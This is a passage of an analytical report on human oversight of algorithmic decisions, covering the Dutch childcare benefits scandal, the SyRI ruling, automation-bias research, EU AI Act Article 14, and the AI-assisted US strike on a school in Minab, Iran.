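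One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, although the director of the benefits division said it could not produce a high score by itself. Foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, so the tax authority had a legitimate reason to look at nationality. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it scored a lawful resident with a foreign passport as riskier than a Dutch neighbour whose application was otherwise identical. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this was discriminatory and that a less intrusive method would have worked. The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

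The government's position on this wavered. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary for finance endorsed the regulator's conclusions in July 2020. A year later, the government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor.

### What the reviewing official knew

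The official who opened a selected file could look at what the parent had entered, phone them, ask for documents or invite them to the counter. The official could then release the payment, change the amount or label the parent a fraudster. This reviewer had more power than the caseworker in the housing benefit office who only clicks "confirm".

But the official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority admitted to the regulator in writing that the person handling the case "does not know why the system selects a case". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the official had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

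Because the score came without reasons, officials had nothing specific to check. Had they known that a score rested on the distance to the nursery, they could have asked about it and dropped the matter if the parent worked nearby. Instead, they had to look for anything that might be wrong, and the scheme required so much paperwork that they could usually find something. They also could not tell whether the suspicion came partly from the parent's nationality, so they could neither discount it nor report it. Even a place in the top 100 proved little, because the list had to be filled in months when most applications were fine.

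Mistakes could also feed back into the model because the tax authority kept training it on new examples. If an official treated a missing signature as an incorrect application, similar applications could score higher the next time.

Showing officials the reasons for a score might still have helped less than one would hope, because officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality. Amnesty International also reports that civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". An official who thinks this way and sees "not Dutch" among the reasons for a score may well take it as confirmation.

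### What happened to families

When the model selected a case, the tax authority held up the payment and usually asked the parent for proof. Parents who asked what was missing or incorrect often got no answer. For an error as small as forgetting to sign the nursery contract or paying their own share of the fees late, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits. These demands easily reached tens of thousands of euros, payable at once. Parents lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

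A second label made repayment even harder. Parents already marked as fraudsters automatically received the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if they had received more than €10,000 in benefits in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. The rule used no machine learning, and nobody checked what the parents had intended. The label barred them from paying in instalments, and the tax authority used the €3,000 threshold simply to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. According to the tax authority's own online calculator, a single parent with two children and a full-time minimum-wage job could receive more than €3,000 a month, and would therefore pass the €10,000 threshold within four months. The rule meant that the parents who most needed the benefit were treated as having acted in bad faith.

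The model did not cause all of this, and Amnesty International does not argue that it did. Many families came under suspicion through a separate team that investigated childminding agencies and nurseries for organised fraud. The tax authority says this team did not use the model to choose its cases, though it sometimes looked up the risk scores of parents it was already investigating. In those families' cases, officials both raised the suspicion and reviewed it. The affair is therefore weak evidence about how much damage an algorithm does, but better evidence about review, because the same failures appeared whether a model or a person raised the suspicion.

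### Who found out

Childcare providers were the first to notice. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax office kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to the Dutch tax news site Nextens. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents had lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign descent. Neither had authority over the tax office, but both could see many affected families at once, which no single parent could.

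In 2016 and 2017, four official advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the tax authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families, but the wider practice continued.

The data protection regulator had stronger powers, but the tax authority gave it a wrong answer. The regulator received its first complaint about nationality in April 2017 and asked the tax authority about it. In July the tax authority replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division acknowledged that the reply had been partly incorrect and partly incomplete. The nationality indicator had stayed in the model for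 fifteen months after the reply and was removed six months before the director's acknowledgement.

The regulator's inspectors visited the tax authority's offices that same month, questioned staff and examined the systems, where they found a person listed as both Dutch and Turkish. In January 2020 the system still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens. An employee had deleted database searches that sorted applicants by nationality, citing privacy law, and only one set of results survived, in a colleague's files. The tax authority had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify when the nationality indicator first came into use.

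The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated the affair together, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers about it. In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee of inquiry, which published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. Amnesty International's analysis of the risk model followed in October 2021, after the cabinet had fallen. The analysis drew mainly on the regulator's report and parliamentary papers, so it contributed more legal argument than new facts.

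### The consequences

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. This was a heavier political sanction than most administrative failures bring, but it came only two months before a scheduled election, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister a year later with the same four parties. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Nextens reports that the data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million. Because a fine on a ministry moves public money from one government account to another, it is unclear whom it deters.

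Repairing the damage has cost far more. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion, according to the state secretary's answers in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The average victim had received about €40,400 after a full assessment. About a third of the recognised victims, 14,805 parents, had failed an initial check and were recognised only later. So the officials who reviewed the damage also missed many cases when they worked quickly, though here a second, fuller review caught the errors.

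According to the same answers, judges ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date in 14,083 cases, nearly four in five. Each missed deadline could cost the state a penalty payment. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. In Becker's terms, detection was almost certain and the penalty was real, but the office lacked the capacity to comply, and the officials who missed the deadlines did not pay the penalties themselves.

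Poor records still make it hard to determine who was entitled to compensation. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received it. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) calls the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit for supposedly not answering a letter. The mailing records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. Only a complete reassessment could establish the number, and the state secretary refuses to put families through one.

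### SyRI: a secret that cost the state its case

A few months before the regulator's report, the Dutch state lost a lawsuit over another fraud detection system. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") linked files from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, housing, property and fines. If a person matched a risk model, the ministry of social affairs could issue a "risk report" marking that person as worth investigating. The report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

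A coalition of civil rights groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined the case. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The state had described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, without self-learning. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court said it was therefore "unable to assess the correctness" of the state's description. The state also pointed to a human check that removed false positives before any report went out. The court found this insufficient because outsiders could not see how officials made the final selection.

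The outcome depended on the state having the burden of proof. Under Article 8, a state that intrudes on private life has to show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. The claimants argued that SyRI, which the government had used only in poor "problem" districts, stigmatised the people who lived there. The court found a risk of discrimination, though it did not find that SyRI actually discriminated. Nobody could verify that the state had dealt with this risk, and that lack of evidence counted against the state.

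Parents in the benefits affair were in the opposite position. They had to prove that they were entitled to the money while the tax authority withheld what was wrong with their claim, so they suffered the consequences of its secrecy. A rule that puts those consequences on the party keeping the secret changes that party's incentives, because an agency must then either let somebody check the system or lose the right to use it.

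The state reasonably worried that cheats would study the model, and the judgment allows for that concern. The court objected to secrecy without other safeguards "to compensate for this lack of insight", which suggests that a confidential review might have been enough. No such review existed. Each agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary. The steering group that advised on projects could not bind anyone, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. Only five SyRI projects had started since 2015, so checking each one independently would not have been much of a burden.

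The ruling has limits as a model for oversight. The judges took the government's word that it was not using deep learning at the time. The case lasted almost two years and needed organisations with the means to bring it. It also depended on a human rights treaty that put the burden of proof on the state. Someone who sues a private company often has to prove fault, and the company's secrecy makes that harder.

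### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Most rules on government algorithms put their trust in a reviewer like the Dutch official. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend such a person. They include laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Green sorts them into three approaches, from the least to the most demanding:

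- Twenty documents restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The best known is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.
- Others stress the reviewer's discretion, so that the algorithm advises and a person makes the final decision.
- The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

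The Dutch risk model would have passed the weakest test, because an official reviewed every high-scoring application. It would probably have passed the middle test too.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring human review makes a bad algorithm look safe and lets vendors and agencies shift blame onto low-level staff, much as Elish describes.

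His alternative has two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight. The agency would then publish the justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

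This would have forced the Dutch tax authority to test its reviewers in 2013, when it had a model but no evidence about them. It would also have shown outsiders the nationality indicator, assuming the tax authority described the model honestly, which its 2017 letter to the regulator gives some reason to doubt. The second stage looks less dependable. Dutch politicians wanted a tough line on benefit fraud in 2013, and a public vote just after the Bulgarian case might have approved the model. Democratic approval protects people from an agency that acts without a mandate, but it does much less to protect an unpopular minority when the agency is doing what the majority wants. That minority would have to rely on Green's ban on algorithms that violate fundamental rights, which someone independent would need to apply.

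### Experiments on human reviewers

The evidence for Green's first flaw includes much research on automation bias. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The radiologists had the images in front of them and were trained to read them, so better information alone does not cure automation bias.

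An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, is closer to the Dutch case because it concerns discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. The decisions were simulated, and participants might have been more careful with real applicants. Still, the Dutch officials also worked for an organisation with its own interests, and nobody gave them such guidance.

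Reviewers do sometimes improve decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each family reported to them. A technical fault caused the software to show wrong scores for some calls. Staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study is unusually good evidence because it examined decisions made in a real office rather than a laboratory.

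The hotline staff did not see the reasons behind a score either, but they could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records. This suggests that reviewers can correct an opaque system if they have separate evidence and an open question to answer. The Dutch officials could also gather separate evidence, but they had to decide whether a parent had made any mistake, and under the rules almost any mistake was enough to count against the parent.

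The EDPS paper adds that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. Its example of missing authority is the British exam regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to set grades in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40 percent of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The paper recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and apply safeguards accordingly. This default is sensible because it would have stopped the tax authority from citing its reviewers as proof of human judgment before anyone knew how often they disagreed with the model.

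### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act would have changed

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim benefits, so the article would cover a model like the Dutch one. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, so it does not yet bind any benefits agency.

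The general rule is that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risk and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The tax authority had its own model and would have been responsible for both. The fourth paragraph then lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

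- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions. The Dutch officials would have had to learn how often high scores turned out to be false alarms.
- Stay aware of automation bias. The article asks only for awareness, and the mammogram experiment gives little reason to think that awareness is enough.
- Interpret the output correctly. This is the clause the tax authority would most clearly have broken, because nobody can interpret a score without knowing anything about where it came from.
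- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The Dutch officials could already do this, since they could release a payment despite a high score.
- Intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. An official who reviews single files has little use for one. It would have helped a supervisor who saw that the selected parents were disproportionately foreign, if anyone had been counting.

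A final paragraph requires two people to confirm each match made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, but it does not apply to decisions about benefits.

Article 14 would thus have remedied the official's ignorance of the score, the failure most closely tied to the model. It would not have changed the €3,000 threshold or the rule that a family could lose its entire allowance over a missing signature, because those were policies, not AI. It also would not have covered the search for every Ghanaian applicant, which was an ordinary database query. The article does not protect overseers from superiors who need to show that money is being recovered, although another part of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary authority and to support them.

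The nationality indicator was already illegal. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that it broke the national privacy law in force until May 2018 and then the GDPR. Another rule would have changed little while the regulator was relying on a false letter. Article 14 also gives the parents no rights. Article 86 will entitle people to an explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions about them. However, parents can use that right only if they know such a system was involved, and the Dutch parents did not know.

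## A human decision in AI-assisted targeting: the strike on the Minab school

A Dutch official who doubted a risk score could phone the parent, but officers reviewing a proposed military target can rarely make such a check, so they depend on the file. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-supported system, to draw up target lists. The military maintains that human commanders decide on every strike.

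### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the two parts that came out of it. One is a set of algorithms, trained on huge amounts of drone and satellite footage, that pick out vehicles, people and other objects. The other, the Maven Smart System, combines such detections with radar, satellite and text data on a single display. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place.

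By March 2026 every regional command of the US military used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that month, the Pentagon announced that Maven would become a "program of record", which secures its long-term funding.

More than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the system (cited in GZERO Media, 2026). She says large language models raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. One of those models is Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Claude as an extra layer of reasoning inside Maven. Brennan also reports that Admiral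 Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

### From a proposed target to a strike

Under US doctrine, a planned strike passes through roughly these stages:

1. A commander sets the aims of the campaign, such as disabling the enemy's navy.
2. Analysts search the intelligence for places that matter to those aims and propose them as targets. They rely on central databases of foreign facilities, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees.
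3. Intelligence staff check that each place is what the database says it is. Lawyers and planners check that attacking it would be lawful, and compare it with a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals.
4. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.
5. A commander with the necessary authority approves the target, often as one entry on a long list.
6. A crew launches the weapon. Sailors who fire a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies more than a thousand kilometres, never see what it hits.
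7. Analysts assess the damage.

People formally decide at the first, third, fifth and sixth stages, and AI is used mostly at the others. Defense One (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools in the Iran war helped to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan missions and assess damage. The commander who approves a list at stage five cannot repeat the earlier work for every entry. The approval is therefore no more reliable than the checks at stage three, which are useful only if they draw on evidence that the proposal didn't already contain.

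### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define an appropriate level or require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

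The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, and a Tomahawk flying to coordinates that people have chosen does not select a target. So software can propose a building and a missile can destroy it without either needing the senior review.

The directive covers machines that attack on their own. The law of war already obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to verify any target, whatever software they use, so a defender of the directive can say that it need not go further. But that general duty does not specify how recent the evidence must be, how much time a reviewer needs, or whether the reviewer must look at anything other than the system's own file.

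### The strike of 28 February

US officials said the air strikes began at 9.45 am local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The school began sending pupils home once news of the war arrived, but many parents had half an hour or less to get there. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit at about 11.16. A second hit less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area. The provincial governor put the attack earlier, at 10.45.

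The missiles seem to have hit the buildings they were aimed at. A Reuters investigation, carried in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. At least one American Tomahawk hit the cluster of buildings. The pattern of explosions suggests that the planners had chosen several buildings in what they took to be one military compound.

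Estimates of the death toll have converged since March. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave the early figure from UN and Iranian officials. In April the county prosecutor lowered it after further work to identify the bodies, some of it by DNA. A UN fact-finding mission later gave its own count, reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

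| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN and Iranian officials in March, via Livingstone | at least 168 | more than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Minab prosecutor in April, via Airwars | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated in October | at least 157 | 123, all aged 13 or younger |
| UN fact-finding mission, via EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |

Airwars identified all 157 by name. Some American accounts still use a figure of 175, which is probably too high.

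### How a school came to be on the target list

Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. As of June, the US had not formally admitted causing any civilian harm, according to Airwars. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Anything more specific about how the school got onto the target list comes from unnamed officials or outside analysts.

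The outside analysts' evidence is strongest on the age of the intelligence, because anyone with old satellite images can check it. The school once stood inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty International's analysis of the images, which Livingstone cites, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website, and Reuters found traces of it online going back years.

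In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation at length, but its headline goes further than the findings. According to this summary, US databases still listed the whole site as military, although the separate walls and entrances were complete by 2017 and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The US military therefore had the correct information for about seven years, but the people choosing targets never saw it.

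Bloomberg's sources also described the rush that followed an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars, although many people shared the work and some of the targets must have been ready long before. Maven let them compile lists in minutes that used to take hours, and its recommendations for the first day included the school site. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag stale or contradictory intelligence, but it didn't.

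Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. That may be true contractually, but if the maker expects users to check the data while users think the software does, nobody checks it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out such misunderstandings.

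Some senior commanders may have known more than the staff did. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays reports by CNN, whose sources said that commanders had been warned about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran and ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". The sources said this led directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, people with the authority to slow the campaign down knew that some of the records were unreliable.

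### The end of the civilian harm programme

Until recently, the Pentagon had specialists who looked for this sort of mistake. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, when Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made "lethality" a priority.

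The Pentagon's main office for reducing civilian harm, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year (The Intercept, 2026). Current and former officials told The Intercept that the remaining nine were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. Central Command's own civilian harm team went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike.

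The centre still exists, so the military formally retains a civilian protection body. Nobody can prove that a full team would have found the school among a thousand targets in a few days, but it would have had a reasonable chance because the evidence was in public satellite images and on the school's own website. A specialist looking for civilians would also have had more reason to check these sources than an analyst trying to complete a target list.

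### Who investigated, and what the public received

The military learned quickly that it was probably responsible. Bloomberg's sources say some personnel knew within hours, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately. The Jerusalem Post reports that two rounds of damage assessment within a week supported the view that the strike was American. On 9 March President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, a claim for which no US official has offered evidence.

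The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. This was more independent than an internal Central Command investigation, but not fully independent, because the general belonged to the same armed forces. The findings also went to Central Command, in April. An official told CNN that more time was needed because the mistakes went back years.

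After a notable strike, DIA analysts would normally review all the available intelligence in a third phase of damage assessment. Military leaders had not ordered this review by early July, and CNN's sources gave conflicting reasons. One said it could not run alongside the formal investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job after that assessment. If the second explanation is right, the penalty in Becker's model is reversed, because the risk falls on people who report bad news.

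Meanwhile Central Command restricted access to the investigation's interviews to a few officers. Keeping them from the public is defensible, because the war was still going on and a detailed account of how the US builds its target lists could help Iran hide potential targets. Early findings may also be wrong, and releasing them could prejudice any disciplinary case. But CNN's sources complained that the restrictions also kept the information from commanders who were still launching strikes and could have used it to avoid another strike like the one on Minab. The need to protect secrets from Iran does not explain withholding the information from those commanders, and it does not rule out a classified report to the congressional committees that oversee the military.

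More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties and the role of AI in choosing targets. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked in a letter on 13 October for a publication date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. EconoTimes, which relays both Crow's request and the Bloomberg report, gives no Pentagon explanation for such a delay.

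The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, after the elections, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Officials had told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Voters are a forum in Bovens's sense, perhaps the only one that can remove a president's party from power, and they voted on a wartime government without seeing the report.

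The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The crime requires intent, and lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for a commander to be reckless about what a building is. The warnings that CNN's sources described would therefore matter a great deal in court, but a trial is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the US can veto a UN Security Council referral.

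None of these accounts names an officer, official or contractor who has faced any consequence for the strike, though that could change once the report is out. For now Minab has an accountability gap, but Matthias's explanation for such gaps doesn't fit this case, because an analyst had spotted the error in 2019.

### Did a human control the strike?

David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the decision. Officials had already told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that this was "human error in wartime". Former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign said much the same to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

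Earlier incidents support their view. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. O'Connor cites the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988 with 290 people on board, long before such software existed. The false record at Minab also predated both the war and Maven's language models. Analysts working by hand from the same database could have proposed the same building. On this view, humans had control but used it badly because their information was out of date.

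If a person made the final decision, as those arguing on the Pentagon's behalf say, then particular people are responsible. The Pentagon can find out who made the decision, what that person saw and how much time he or she had. It has published none of this, so the argument does little to help anyone identify who was responsible.

The opposing view is that a person who sees only the system's file cannot judge independently. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review intelligence that meaningful human control is becoming harder. Manson also thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, even though commanders still make the final call. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Central Command's own preliminary assessment found that the school had been added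 to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

The source of a reviewer's evidence matters more than the reviewer's diligence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings with outdated military labels. A reviewer who checks recent satellite images and catches 80 percent of these errors leaves two of the buildings on the list. A reviewer who rereads the database entries leaves all ten, because the entries themselves are wrong. If a second reviewer, a lawyer and a commander read the same entries, all ten still remain, because the four people are relying on a single piece of evidence for each target.

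We don't know for certain that this happened at Minab. If the unpublished report shows that someone examined a current image of the school and approved it anyway, the failure was quite different. But on the evidence so far, the second view explains more. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the approving commander had causal power, since he or she could have removed the site from the list, but lacked epistemic access. Old data explains why the proposal was wrong, but the later checks couldn't detect the error because of the pace, the missing specialists and the misplaced trust in Maven, none of which the machine decided. If CNN's sources are right, the commander's superiors knew enough to order better checks but preferred speed.

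Reports from Gaza describe approvals with even less scrutiny. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the check often involved little more than confirming that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. In 20 seconds a reviewer might notice an obvious mistake, such as a woman's name, but could hardly test whether the suspicion was justified.

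### Does AI make targeting more accurate?

Central Command has responded to the Minab strike largely by expanding AI's role. According to a September Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

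These changes fit the best argument for military AI, which is that software can compare thousands of old database entries with new satellite images every week and human staff can't. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a human. If such a check had existed in February, it might well have flagged the school. Critics of AI targeting tend to leave out other benefits. Brennan cites an Air Force general who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which makes crews safer.

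Even with the new checks, Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a wrong entry can stay there for the next user, much as the 2019 correction stayed in the wrong system. Staff who trusted Maven too much before it had these checks may trust it even more now. A flag is also useful only if someone has the time and standing to act on it, which was the purpose of the civilian harm teams.

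Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results of a decision afterwards, whether a human or a machine made it. Without such checks, a military can't tell if its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis added that militaries rarely get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

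Outsiders have tried to check for themselves whether AI reduces civilian harm. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, published in November 2026, covers Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The US campaign in Somalia had been going on for a decade before Maven arrived, which allows some comparison between the two periods.

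This is not enough to show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised the toll by itself. The study is better evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer for civilians, since a large improvement ought to have been visible in the data.

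Individual cases are almost as hard to check. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, a farm worker named Barakat was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from an olive press. Barakat lost an arm, and his friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Central Command said publicly that Maven had also helped to identify targets for its strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Up to three civilian deaths were reported in Iraq, and Airwars notes that the Pentagon admitted one casualty in a review it quietly released the following year.

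## Who sets the limits on military AI: Anthropic and the US Department of War

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war against Iran began, the Pentagon publicly declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic develops Claude, one of Maven's language models, and had refused to let the military use it for two purposes. Two federal courts later reviewed the Pentagon's response and reached opposite results. The lawsuits put on record emails and internal memos that the public would not normally see.

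### The contract and the ultimatum

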